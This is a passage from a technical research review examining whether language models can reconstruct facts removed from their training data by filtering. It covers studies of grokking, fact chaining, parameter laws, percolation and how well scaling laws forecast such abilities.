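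How quickly the model generalised depended on $\varphi$, the ratio of inferred facts in the training data to the atomic facts they could be derived from. The main run had $\varphi = 7.2$. At $\varphi = 18$, the model answered 96.7% of the new combinations correctly before it finished fitting the training data, so the delay disappeared. Adding entities while keeping $\varphi$ fixed made no real difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that what matters here is the mix of the data, not its size as earlier work had suggested.

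They explain this by counting what the model has to store. Let $A$ be the number of atomic facts available for combination. A model that memorises must store all of these and every inferred fact in its training data, while a model that chains needs at most two copies of the atomic facts:

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = (1+\varphi)A, \qquad N_{\text{chain}} \le 2A.$$

With 38,000 such facts and $\varphi = 7.2$, memorising takes about 312,000 entries and chaining takes at most 76,000. At $\varphi = 18$, memorising takes 722,000 and chaining still takes at most 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both counts, so chaining gains no relative advantage.

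The count gives the direction of the effect but not a usable threshold. It favours chaining as soon as $\varphi$ exceeds 1, but *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) puts the ratio needed for even slow generalisation at around 3.6. When chaining saves little, a model may take impractically long to learn it.

### Why some facts combine and others do not

The model needs two copies because of the order of its layers. Wang and colleagues traced the computation by replacing individual internal states with those from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. They also decoded which word each state pointed to.

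For example, to answer when Barack's wife was born, the eight-layer model uses the layers up to the fifth to look up who his wife is and store "Michelle" at the position of the word "wife". These layers carry "born in" forward unchanged. The remaining layers combine the two to look up 1964.

The model could already find Michelle when grokking began. The link from that internal state to the final answer was very weak at first and strengthened smoothly during grokking, so the model was building the second hop. Before grokking, it had apparently memorised each full question with its answer.

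The second hop works only if the later layers have their own copy of the fact about Michelle's birth. Storing a copy there doesn't reduce the training loss unless some training example uses that fact as a second hop. No example used the set-aside facts this way, so although the model found the right bridge entity, it could not get from there to the answer.

Comparing two facts requires only one stored copy of each. To determine which of two people is older, the model looks up both ages in parallel in the early layers and compares them in the later ones. After grokking, it could also compare people whose ages it had never seen in a comparison.

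A filter that removes every document combining two dangerous facts leaves them in much the same position as the set-aside facts. This could prevent an ordinary transformer from chaining them, however long it trained. The protection would be weaker if the second fact also appeared in harmless chains, because training would then favor storing it where a second hop could use it. This fits Balesni and colleagues' finding that a model could sometimes chain an invented fact to a real one, but not to another invented fact from a separate document.

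This limit also depends on the model's design. When Wang and colleagues made the first four and last four layers share the same weights, the model learned to combine set-aside facts, though much more slowly than other facts. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reuses layers too, so developers who filter training data for models like it may not be able to rely on this limit.

### Recovering facts that the data leaves out

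Another experiment by Wang and colleagues closely resembles data filtering. They removed about 2,000 atomic facts, such as particular people's ages, from the training data. They kept 108,000 comparisons between these people and others whose ages remained, or more than 50 for each missing fact. If Ann is older than someone aged 41 and younger than someone aged 43, she must be 42, even though her age is not in the training data.

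The researchers then asked the model to compare two people whose ages were both missing. It answered 99.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they asked for the missing ages directly, it could give most of them, and it had learned them gradually during grokking. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, got at most 37.3% of the comparisons right.

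Unlike the models in the fine-tuning experiments, this one had not been pretrained, so it can't have been attaching a new label to a person it had already learned about. But the task was unusually favourable, with only 20 possible values, no false comparisons, and abundant, uniform remaining evidence about each missing value. A web corpus would rarely contain such good evidence about a fact that a developer had tried to remove.

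### Real questions and new facts

Abramov and colleagues tried to produce the same change with questions based on Wikipedia. Their source data had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts ($\varphi \approx 0.5$), and a model with 124 million parameters trained on it never generalised. They used a language model to write more facts and questions, some of them false, which raised the ratio to 8 for comparisons and 6.25 for chains.

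| Questions using facts never combined in training | Original data | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 96% |
| Chaining | 3% | 7% |

With real-world facts, the result therefore holds for comparison but hardly at all for chaining, as the layer-by-layer account would predict. The comparison questions were also easy, such as whether two places were in the same country. When full paragraphs replaced the short statements, the model improved only modestly on unfamiliar combinations.

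Abramov and colleagues also show why high ratios of two-hop facts to atomic facts are uncommon. In a large random network of facts, the ratio can't exceed roughly the average number of facts recorded about each entity. Wang and colleagues' invented entities had 20 facts each, which allowed a ratio of 18. An obscure substance with two or three recorded properties would offer far fewer combinations, and a filter would remove some of those. With so few combinations, chaining is harder to learn from the dangerous subject alone, although a model might learn it from other subjects.

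*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the skill carries over to new facts. The study used transformers with shared weights, which can learn to chain the set-aside facts, and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts after training. When a new fact came first in a chain, the models could often use it immediately. When it came second, they found the bridge entity but failed to reach the answer. To answer correctly in these cases, they needed either another period of grokking or many more examples that used the new facts in combination.

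So even after grokking, these models had not learned a general rule for combining any two facts. He and colleagues argue that grokking mostly connects more facts to a reasoning path that already exists. When they added training examples that used each set-aside fact in both positions, the model reached the same path in about 300,000 steps instead of more than a million. This suggests that, for a filter, the number of documents that use a fact could matter as much as the number that state it.

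The researchers also produced what they call fake grokking. They added examples in which the set-aside facts appeared only in second place. Accuracy made its usual delayed jump, but the model did not reach its answers through the bridge entity, and it later failed to chain new facts with old ones. A laboratory therefore can't tell from a jump in accuracy which mechanism the model has learned.

### From training time to model size

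In Wang and colleagues' experiments, larger models generalised in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way, and no size they tried could chain the set-aside facts. If all models are trained for the same number of steps, a small model may stop before the jump in generalisation and a large one after it, so a sudden change over training time can appear as a sudden change with model size.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this for modular division, using models of many widths. They found that the number of passes needed to generalise, $T_{\text{gen}}$, fell with the number of parameters $P$ approximately as

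$$T_{\text{gen}} \propto P^{-1.11}.$$

Under this law, doubling the parameters cuts the time to generalise by slightly more than half. If a model would need ten times the planned training to generalise, one with about eight times the parameters could do so within the plan. A laboratory could in principle estimate the number of parameters needed by training small models for longer than usual.

The time needed to memorise fell even faster over part of the range. Small models generalised without any delay because they learned the rule faster than they memorised the answers. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became quicker than learning the rule. Larger models showed a delay because they memorised sooner, not because they took longer to learn the rule. Across ten datasets, the predicted size at which grokking begins had a correlation of 0.988 with the observed size, but it was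 typically about 48% too high. Changing the training settings altered this error, so a forecaster would need to recalibrate for each new training method.

Huang and colleagues found that size had less regular effects. With 2,600 training examples of modular addition, models of widths 24 to 40 scored zero, although some narrower and wider ones did better. A forecaster testing only those widths would have seen no useful trend. With 4,000 examples or more, scores rose consistently with size.

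Huang and colleagues then required the model to memorise random answers to subtraction problems as well. The ability to add now appeared only in models about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition alone. They suggest that this resembles pretraining, in which a model must memorise many facts while it learns general abilities, and that large models succeed because they have capacity to spare. If spare capacity were the full explanation, doubling the amount to memorise should have changed the size at which addition appeared, but it had little effect.

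Taken together, the experiments make it plausible that a change over training time can appear as a threshold in model size. They don't give a conversion rate for language models. The clean law comes from a task in which every model can eventually learn the rule, whereas an ordinary transformer may never learn to chain certain facts however large it is. (Calculating the size and data that implicit inference needs is a separate problem.)

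### From many passes to one

The grokking experiments repeat a small dataset far more often than developers repeat web text. Wang and colleagues' model fitted its training data after about 23 passes, but took more than 1,100 to generalise almost perfectly. Developers train most language models on each pretraining document about once. The same fact may still appear in thousands of documents, but in different wordings and surrounded by other information.

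More data shortens or removes the delay in nearly all of these experiments. Song and Ye extrapolated their laws to predict that no model would grok consistently above a certain dataset size. This was approximately right, as they found consistent grokking slightly above that size but none in their largest datasets. A long plateau followed by a jump therefore seems more likely when a developer repeats a small specialised collection many times, and one should not expect it for a common subject in pretraining.

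Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten copies saved at equal intervals during pretraining. The loss on some groups of documents levelled off before the model improved on related test questions, and the delay was longer for harder material. No single jump occurred across all subjects. The researchers call this pattern local grokking.

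The evidence is weaker than that name suggests. Li and colleagues counted a document as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable, which in single-pass training can happen before the model has read the document. They also grouped test questions by the saved copy of the model from which its answers stayed correct, and that grouping by itself creates a jump in accuracy. The study shows that test scores can keep rising after loss on some material has stopped improving. It doesn't establish that the model switched from memorising to using a rule, which is the change Nanda and colleagues found.

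Li and colleagues also found a possible progress measure in OLMoE. Each of the model's layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each input to only a few of them. As the model improved, it sent related inputs through increasingly similar experts. Measures of this similarity had correlations of at least 0.92 in absolute value with benchmark scores, while the ordinary loss correlated much less consistently. But the correlations cover only the period after the scores had begun their sustained rise, when any steadily changing quantity will tend to match them. The result supports using these measures to monitor progress, but not yet to give early warning.

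### Could internal measures give early warning?

Within a single training run, researchers can forecast when an ability will emerge if they know which mechanism forms first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* demonstrated this for the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. A component that attends to the previous token forms before this ability. Across 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, an alarm based on this component came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. An alarm based on loss gave only 50 steps' notice. The rule was fixed in advance and tested on ten new networks of a different width, and its predicted time range was correct for all ten.

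In the same study, the alarm also gave false alarms in all ten networks that could not acquire the ability, when they were trained on an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. Also requiring an early sign in the network's output removed the false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. In the study's grokking experiments, a more complicated monitor tuned to avoid false alarms stopped giving useful warning when the researchers changed the training method. This is a serious problem because laboratories change their methods with nearly every new model.

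For chaining, the appearance of the bridge entity inside the network is not a reliable sign that a model will begin to infer. In He and colleagues' models, it would have given ample warning, since the bridge entity appeared reliably after about 300,000 steps and correct answers about the set-aside facts became stable only after a million. But it would have been a false alarm in Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer, which found the right bridge entity for set-aside facts and never learned to answer. With fake grokking, the score can rise even though the model never uses the bridge entity. The strength of the link between the bridge entity and the answer would probably be a better measure, since it grew smoothly as the second hop formed.

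Other recent evidence also suggests that internal changes can come before changes in output, but it is limited. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports an internal signal just above a threshold fixed in advance when a looped model answered only 2.5% of new two-hop questions correctly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that language models can distinguish two possible next tokens internally before their output reflects the difference. That gap is largest early in training, so it may give little warning of an ability that appears near the end of a long run.

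Inferring a filtered fact from scattered evidence is harder to monitor, because there may be no bridge entity and nobody has identified a general precursor. The laboratory can still test saved copies of the model for the missing fact, as Wang and colleagues did with the missing ages, but only after the expensive run has begun. It could use an internal measure to forecast the inference before the run only if that measure changed predictably from small models to large ones. In these experiments, nobody used an internal measure to forecast when a larger model would begin to infer.

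## Can the model size and data that implicit inference needs be calculated?

Researchers can roughly calculate both for small artificial worlds in which they know every fact and rule, but nobody has done it for a real training corpus. The existing formulas estimate how large a model must be to infer as well as possible, or how much training it needs to learn a general skill, whereas a laboratory would want to know when a model could infer one particular fact.

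### The smallest sufficient model

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied grokking with chained facts, looked for the smallest model that can fill in missing facts as well as any larger one. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, they trained models from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of entities joined by labelled links, such as "DC is the capital of the USA". Each link was one training example.

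Some links followed from others by rules that the training data never stated. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers held back some of these links and asked the models to complete them by choosing among ten entities. This task is closer to the filtering problem than an ordinary two-hop question is, because its questions don't specify which facts to combine.

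The models had between 0.3 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, random numbers replaced all the names, so the models could not use the meaning of a name as a clue.

Larger models always fitted the training links better. On the missing links, though, long training produced a U-shaped curve: the loss fell as models got larger and then rose again, because the largest models overfitted. They could do as well as the best smaller model if training stopped earlier. The researchers therefore defined the optimal model size using each model's best result at any point in training:

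$$N^{*} = \min\{N : \ell_{\text{best}}(N) \le \ell^{*} + \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{best}}(N)$ is the lowest test loss that a model with $N$ parameters reaches, $\ell^{*}$ is the lowest that any model reaches, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

The U shape appeared after far more passes through the same data than in ordinary pretraining, so it is no reason to think that very large language models will lose the ability to infer.

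### Graph search entropy

Wang and colleagues then varied the graphs one property at a time. The optimal size rose with the number of links, entities and kinds of relation, but the number of rules barely affected it. They combined these effects in a measure they call graph search entropy:

$$H = N_e\,(\log\lambda + H_r).$$

$N_e$ is the number of entities. The terms in brackets measure how unpredictable each step is in a random walk along the graph's links.

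The number $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table of which entities link to which. The number of possible routes grows by roughly a factor of $\lambda$ with each extra step. If every entity had 16 onward links, $\lambda$ would be 16, and $\log_2\lambda$ would be 4 bits.

$H_r$ is the uncertainty about which kind of relation the next step will follow:

$$H_r = -\sum_i \rho_i \sum_j S_{ij}\log S_{ij}.$$

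Here $\rho_i$ is the share of time the walk spends at entity $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is the chance that it leaves that entity by relation $j$. With four equally likely relations, $H_r$ is 2 bits, so each entity in this example contributes 6 bits in total.

Across the artificial graphs, the optimal size rose roughly in a straight line with $H$. The line accounted for 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$), and its slope was about 124 parameters per bit. For 10,000 entities at 6 bits each, the slope gives

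$$10{,}000 \times 6 \times 124 \approx 7.4 \text{ million parameters}.$$

This ignores the line's intercept, so it is really the number of parameters that 60,000 extra bits would add.

The researchers checked the line on FB15K-237, a real knowledge graph with 14,505 entities, 237 kinds of relation and about 310,000 links. The predicted optimal model size was very close to the observed one, which is a good result for a line fitted only to artificial graphs, but it is a single check. When they wrote the same links as English sentences, the trend with model size was noisier.

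They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the optimal size grows in proportion to $H$. One assumption is that the number of values a model must store for each entity grows no faster than the uncertainty about the answer. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence for the law than the proof is.

### Why memorising looks 250 times cheaper

At 124 parameters per bit, each parameter supports about 0.008 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found a far higher figure for memorisation in a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6. Taken at face value, the 2-bit figure would mean that inference takes about 250 times as many parameters per bit as memorisation.

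But the two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li generated fictional people by choosing their attributes at random, and counted the information in those choices. An employer chosen from 263 companies adds about 8 bits. Graph search entropy measures how unpredictable a walk through a finished graph is. Its two terms also overlap, since knowing the next entity usually reveals which relation led there. It is better to treat $H$ as an index of complexity than as the amount of information a model has to store.

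A rough conversion gives a much smaller gap. Some of the artificial graphs had 10,000 entities and 100,000 links. Specifying one entity out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so memorising where every link leads takes about 1.3 million bits, or about 0.7 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits only after seeing each fact 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, which is about how often the models in the graph experiments saw each link, they stored 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, storing the same links would take 1.3 million parameters. If such a graph had 6 bits of search entropy per entity, the 7.4 million parameters in the earlier example would be about 6 to 11 times the number needed for memorising.

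Simple chaining may need even less extra capacity. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The amount the models could learn best matched the hypothesis that they stored every fact twice, as in the grokking experiments. The match was loose, since the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter even on single facts, but it suggests that chaining takes about twice as much capacity as memorizing. One reason for the lower requirement may be that these questions name the relations to follow, while a model completing a graph has to discover which rule applies.

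A calculation of capacity can show that a model is large enough to infer, but not that it will. When Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations per person from 17 to 4, some small models filled their capacity with memorised answers to two-hop questions and never learned to combine facts, although they had enough capacity for that better solution.

### How much practice each extra hop takes

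Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training data a model needs to learn to chain facts together. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that required combining those facts, each with its answer. The training text did not include the intermediate steps, and the test questions used combinations that were not in it. The larger of their two invented worlds had 500 people and 20 kinds of relation.

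| Hops | Training questions needed for 80% accuracy | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy with the next smaller amount tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 (×1) | 50% | Not tested |
| 3 | 200,000 (×10) | 25% | 4.9% (×5) |
| 4 | 2,000,000 (×100) | 12.5% | 6.3% (×50) |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many questions. In the smaller world, with half as many people and relations, three hops required ×5 and four required ×20. Accuracy also rose abruptly, from 6.3% to 100% when the number of four-hop questions doubled. A developer who had tested only the smaller amounts would have seen almost no sign of the ability.

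The researchers found that the amount of training data needed depends on the number of possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible sequences of two and 160,000 of four. When they kept four hops but allowed only one relation at each of the first two, the ×1 amount of data was enough. A narrow technical subject may involve only a few relations, such as "reacts with" or "produces", so the tenfold rule could overstate how much training data a model needs to chain facts in that subject.

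More parameters did not substitute for data. On the smaller world, GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters needed the same multiples as the smallest one.

The order of the data mattered much more. Yao and colleagues used curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. When they began with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, the data required for four-hop questions fell from ×100 to ×5. The total, including the easier questions, fell from 2 million to about 232,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped only a little. A forecast based on earlier models could therefore be badly wrong if a laboratory changed only the order of its training data.

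For a related task, *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that, without a curriculum, a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A suitable curriculum reduces this growth to polynomial.

### How many layers a chain needs

Models also needed more layers to follow longer chains. In the smaller world, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% with two layers to 96% with three. Three-hop accuracy rose from 55% with three layers to 100% with four, and four-hop accuracy rose from 83% with four layers to 95% with five. Yao and colleagues found that successive layers in a successful model looked up one intermediate person after another.

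They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ for a chain of $k$ hops, assuming that where the model directs its attention doesn't depend on the person in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits used for each internal value, $d$ is the model's width, and $H$ is now the number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The bound is too weak to be of much practical use. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16 bits, it requires a second layer only when the chain exceeds a million hops.

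*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* analyses a task in which the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hops, $k$, rather than in proportion to $k$. Each layer can join the previous layer's results in pairs, which doubles the number of hops covered. So a laboratory can't calculate the longest chain a model could follow just by counting its layers.

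### Counting the evidence for an inference

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, tried to predict from the training data alone which inferences would succeed. Suppose that Ann's employer and Bob's landlord are the same person, so any question about that person has the same answer under either description. Each time a question appears in the training data with its answer under both descriptions, the model gets evidence that the descriptions are interchangeable. It can then apply an answer it has seen under one description to the other.

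In a world with 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples gave every ordinary test question at least one such piece of evidence, but in practice one was not enough. With 10,000 examples, models learned well-supported answers much faster than poorly supported ones. On questions that no such substitution could reach, accuracy stayed at chance no matter how long the models trained.

Chang and colleagues also calculated that the data requirement grows between $n^2$ and $n^{2.5}$, where $n$ is the number of symbols, so doubling $n$ multiplies the requirement by about four to six. The measured exponent stayed stable in models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For filtering, this suggests counting the separate contexts that support an inference rather than the remaining documents, because one clue repeated a hundred times and a hundred different clues could give the same document count.

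All these experiments give models far more practice at combining facts than ordinary text does. Less practice may help explain the poor two-hop results in the 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, whose largest models were about ten times the size of the largest GPT-2 that Yao and colleagues trained. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said who shared a birth year with whom. The best models scored about 50%, against 33% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

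Those facts were in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure how well models combine stored facts. But it suggests that size and a trillion tokens of ordinary text may not be enough to teach models to combine facts. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining. If developers do so, their models might also get better at combining facts on subjects the developers have filtered.

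### Parts that improve smoothly

Another group of theories concerns when a combined ability will appear if its parts improve gradually. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on shapes of different colours and sizes, then asked for combinations missing from the training data. The models learned to draw a small blue triangle quite suddenly, even though their average score for shape, size and colour had risen smoothly. Colour improved last, which delayed the combined ability.

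As with recalling five facts at once, the chances multiply. The researchers add training time to that calculation: at each step, the model has a chance $p$ of learning each of the $n$ parts that it still lacks. If it learns the parts independently and never forgets them, the chance that it has them all after $t$ steps is

$$P(t) = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and five parts, this is 1% after 50 steps, 10% after 100 and 49% after 200. An even chance takes about 70 steps for one part, 200 for five and 270 for ten, so going from five parts to ten delays the ability by only about a third. Making one part ten times harder to learn causes a much longer delay, because an even chance of learning that part alone takes about 700 steps. If the same reasoning applies to filtered facts, a fact is not necessarily safe because recovering it takes many common pieces of knowledge, and it is better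 protected if recovering it takes a single rare piece.

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training images of a particular kind from 0 to 300. The model needed about ten to learn to change an object's colour, and more to learn to change its shape. They suggest that an imperfect filter might be enough if it leaves fewer examples than the model needs. But that number differed between two concepts even in so small a setting, and the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model would need fewer examples.

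### When scattered clues connect

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses a theory from physics to explain a sudden change as data accumulates. The model was trained on an artificial language in which each entity can have only the properties of its class, much as a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The training text showed only some of the valid pairs of entity and property, and the model had to infer the rest.

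Each pair in the text can be drawn as a link between an entity and a property. At first the links form many small islands. As more appear, the islands merge, and at a certain point one large cluster forms. This is percolation. If the links are random, it happens at about

$$M_c \approx \sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$$

links, where $|E|$ is the number of entities and $|K|$ the number of properties. With 100 entities and 10,000 properties, the threshold is about 1,000 links out of a million possible pairs. Above it, a chain of links joins many entities to properties that they have never appeared with, which gives the model a basis for inferring that they belong together.

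The experiment tested how much training a model needs before it begins to generalise. The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles this amount. The models' ability to judge which properties an entity could have matched the prediction. But learning to unscramble sentences about those properties took eight times as much training, because the training needed grew with the number of properties raised to the power of 1.5. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, this power rose to nearly 2, which they cannot explain.

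The theory therefore worked for recognising that things belong together, but not for a task that uses this knowledge. Recovering a filtered fact is probably more like that task, since knowing how to make a substance takes much more than knowing that it belongs to a dangerous class.

The formula still shows how a filter could fail even if the model stays the same size. A filter might leave slightly too few links to connect the evidence. If the developer then collected more text and applied the same filter, the new harmless documents could supply the missing links.

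### What a laboratory would have to know

To use any of these formulas, a laboratory would need information about its filtered corpus that it does not normally have.

| Formula or finding | What the laboratory would have to know |
|---|---|
| Parameter law (Wang and colleagues) | The entities that remain after filtering, and all the links between them |
| Data needed for each hop (Yao and colleagues) | The length of the chain, the number of possible relations, and how many examples combine facts |
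| Supporting contexts (Chang and colleagues) | Which descriptions are interchangeable, and how often the text shows it |
| Multiplicative emergence (Okawa and colleagues) | Every part the inference needs, and how fast the model learns the hardest one |
| Percolation (Lubana and colleagues) | Which entities and properties belong together, and which pairs the text still contains |

Wang and colleagues suggest automatically extracting a knowledge graph from the corpus and calculating its search entropy, but they warn that their results do not apply directly to pretraining on large bodies of text. For example, a corpus with 100 million entities at 10 bits each would need about 124 billion parameters, well within the size of current models. However, this estimate extends their linear relationship by a factor of several thousand, since their graphs had fewer than 15,000 entities.

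Even a reliable figure of this kind would not be a safe limit. Real names carry meaning, and the researchers expect that models can use that meaning to make inferences with fewer parameters than the law predicts. The optimal size is also the point at which inference stops improving, so a smaller model could already recover a dangerous fact often enough to reach the danger level $p^{*}$.

Search entropy also describes the whole graph, so adding a dozen links about one dangerous substance would barely change it, even though those links might determine whether a model can recover the fact. A laboratory would need to know about the evidence for that specific fact, including how often each piece appears and what surrounds it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful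 text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Two corpora with the same remaining facts could therefore give a model very different amounts of usable knowledge.

Someone would also have to list the routes by which a model could infer the filtered fact. Experts who already know the fact could list the obvious ones, but a model might use a correlation that none of them had noticed. For now, the formulas are more useful for comparing filters than for setting a safe model size. The better of two filters for the same corpus would probably leave fewer independent clues and fewer worked combinations, and make at least one necessary piece of evidence rare. A laboratory could test that ranking by training small models on both filtered versions of the corpus.

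## How far ahead have scaling laws predicted particular abilities?

Some forecasts of a model's score used smaller models with a thousandth of its compute or less, but those smaller models could already do the task some of the time. When the smaller models lacked an ability, the best method that has been tested could forecast it for models with about four times their compute. None of these forecasts concerned implicit inference, although a laboratory could adapt several of the methods to it.

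The extrapolation ratio is a fair way to compare these forecasts. It is the training compute of the model being forecast divided by that of the largest model used to make the forecast. If a laboratory tests models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations and forecasts the score of one trained with $10^{25}$, the ratio is 1,000.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

The usual method has two steps. Researchers first train a series of small models and fit a curve that gives the expected loss at each level of compute. They then fit a second curve that converts loss into a score on the task. The loss can be the general pretraining loss or, better, the loss on the correct answers to the test questions. If $\ell$ is that loss and $p$ the score, a common version is

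$$\ell(C) \approx u - v\log C, \qquad p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(\ell-\ell_0)}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ describe the fall in loss, $\ell_0$ is the loss at which the score reaches one half, and $s$ sets how steeply it rises. (A multiple-choice test also needs a floor at the level of guessing.)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method before training its largest Llama 3 model. Training the small models took between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ operations each. Training the large one took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, about 3,800 times the top of that range. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, the forecast was only slightly too low.

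The factor of 3,800 applies only to the first step. Meta also fitted the second curve to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so it had to extrapolate the link between loss and score only about 50-fold. A laboratory forecasting whether a model can infer a filtered fact could not use older models this way, because their unfiltered training data may have contained the fact.

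The link between loss and score depends on the training data, as do the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn about large models from small ones, reports that the link holds when the architecture or tokeniser changes, but only if the data stay the same. The laboratory would therefore have to refit the second curve using models trained on the filtered text.

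A more recent test of Meta's approach extrapolated much less far. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted the curves to models trained with $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, then trained a model with eight times the largest of those amounts. That model's loss on the correct answers and its overall benchmark score both fell on the predicted curves.

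Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the two steps compound, and they predict the score from compute directly. Their law is

$$-\log p(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

with $p$ rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted it to models with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

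Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such low scores were too noisy and disturbed the fit. This is reasonable for predicting a benchmark score, but someone watching for a model to infer a fact filtered from its training data would have most of their data in the excluded range.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The second predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, so nobody could adjust them to fit the result.

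The coding forecast used almost the same law as Krajewski and colleagues, but applied it to an average over $n$ problems:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attempts at problem $i$ that pass. An average of logarithms gives hard problems much more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, a model that solves one problem every time and another 1% of the time has an average pass rate of 50.5%. Its average log pass rate is the same as that of a model that solves both 10% of the time. The forecast therefore did not directly predict how many problems GPT-4 would solve.

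OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fit the forecasts using only problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

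This is still the most impressive result of its kind, because a thousandfold ratio covers several generations of models. It shows that OpenAI could predict how fast rare successes become common as models grow. It gives no evidence about problems that the small models never solved, and inferring a fact that was carefully filtered out of the training data could easily be one of those problems.

Some abilities did surprise OpenAI's researchers. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a decision by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders cannot repeat the coding forecast to see how general it is because OpenAI did not disclose its full method, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out.

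### Why a score near zero is compatible with almost any forecast

Suppose that a model trained with $10^{22}$ operations recovers a filtered fact 2% of the time, and that the success rate follows a logistic curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_{10} C.$$

The left-hand side is −3.9 when $p$ is 2% and zero when $p$ is 50%. If the slope $b$ is 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, the rate reaches 50% after 3.9 such increases, near $10^{25.9}$ operations. If the slope is 2, the rate reaches 50% near $10^{23.9}$. The two forecasts differ by a factor of almost 90 in compute.

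The slope is hard to estimate from smaller models' scores because they differ so little. The table also includes the direct law that Krajewski and colleagues used, adjusted so that its height and steepness at $10^{22}$ match those of the first curve.

| Curve | Rate at $10^{20}$ | Rate at $10^{21}$ | Rate at $10^{22}$ | Compute at which it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 1 | 0.28% | 0.75% | 2% | $10^{25.9}$ |
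| Logistic, slope 2 | 0.04% | 0.28% | 2% | $10^{23.9}$ |
| Direct law | 0.16% | 0.66% | 2% | $10^{28.9}$ |

With 200 attempts at $10^{21}$ operations, the chance of seeing no successes is 22% under the first curve and 58% under the second, so a laboratory that saw none could hardly rule out either curve. With 10,000 attempts, it would expect about 75 successes under the first curve and 28 under the second, and could easily tell them apart.

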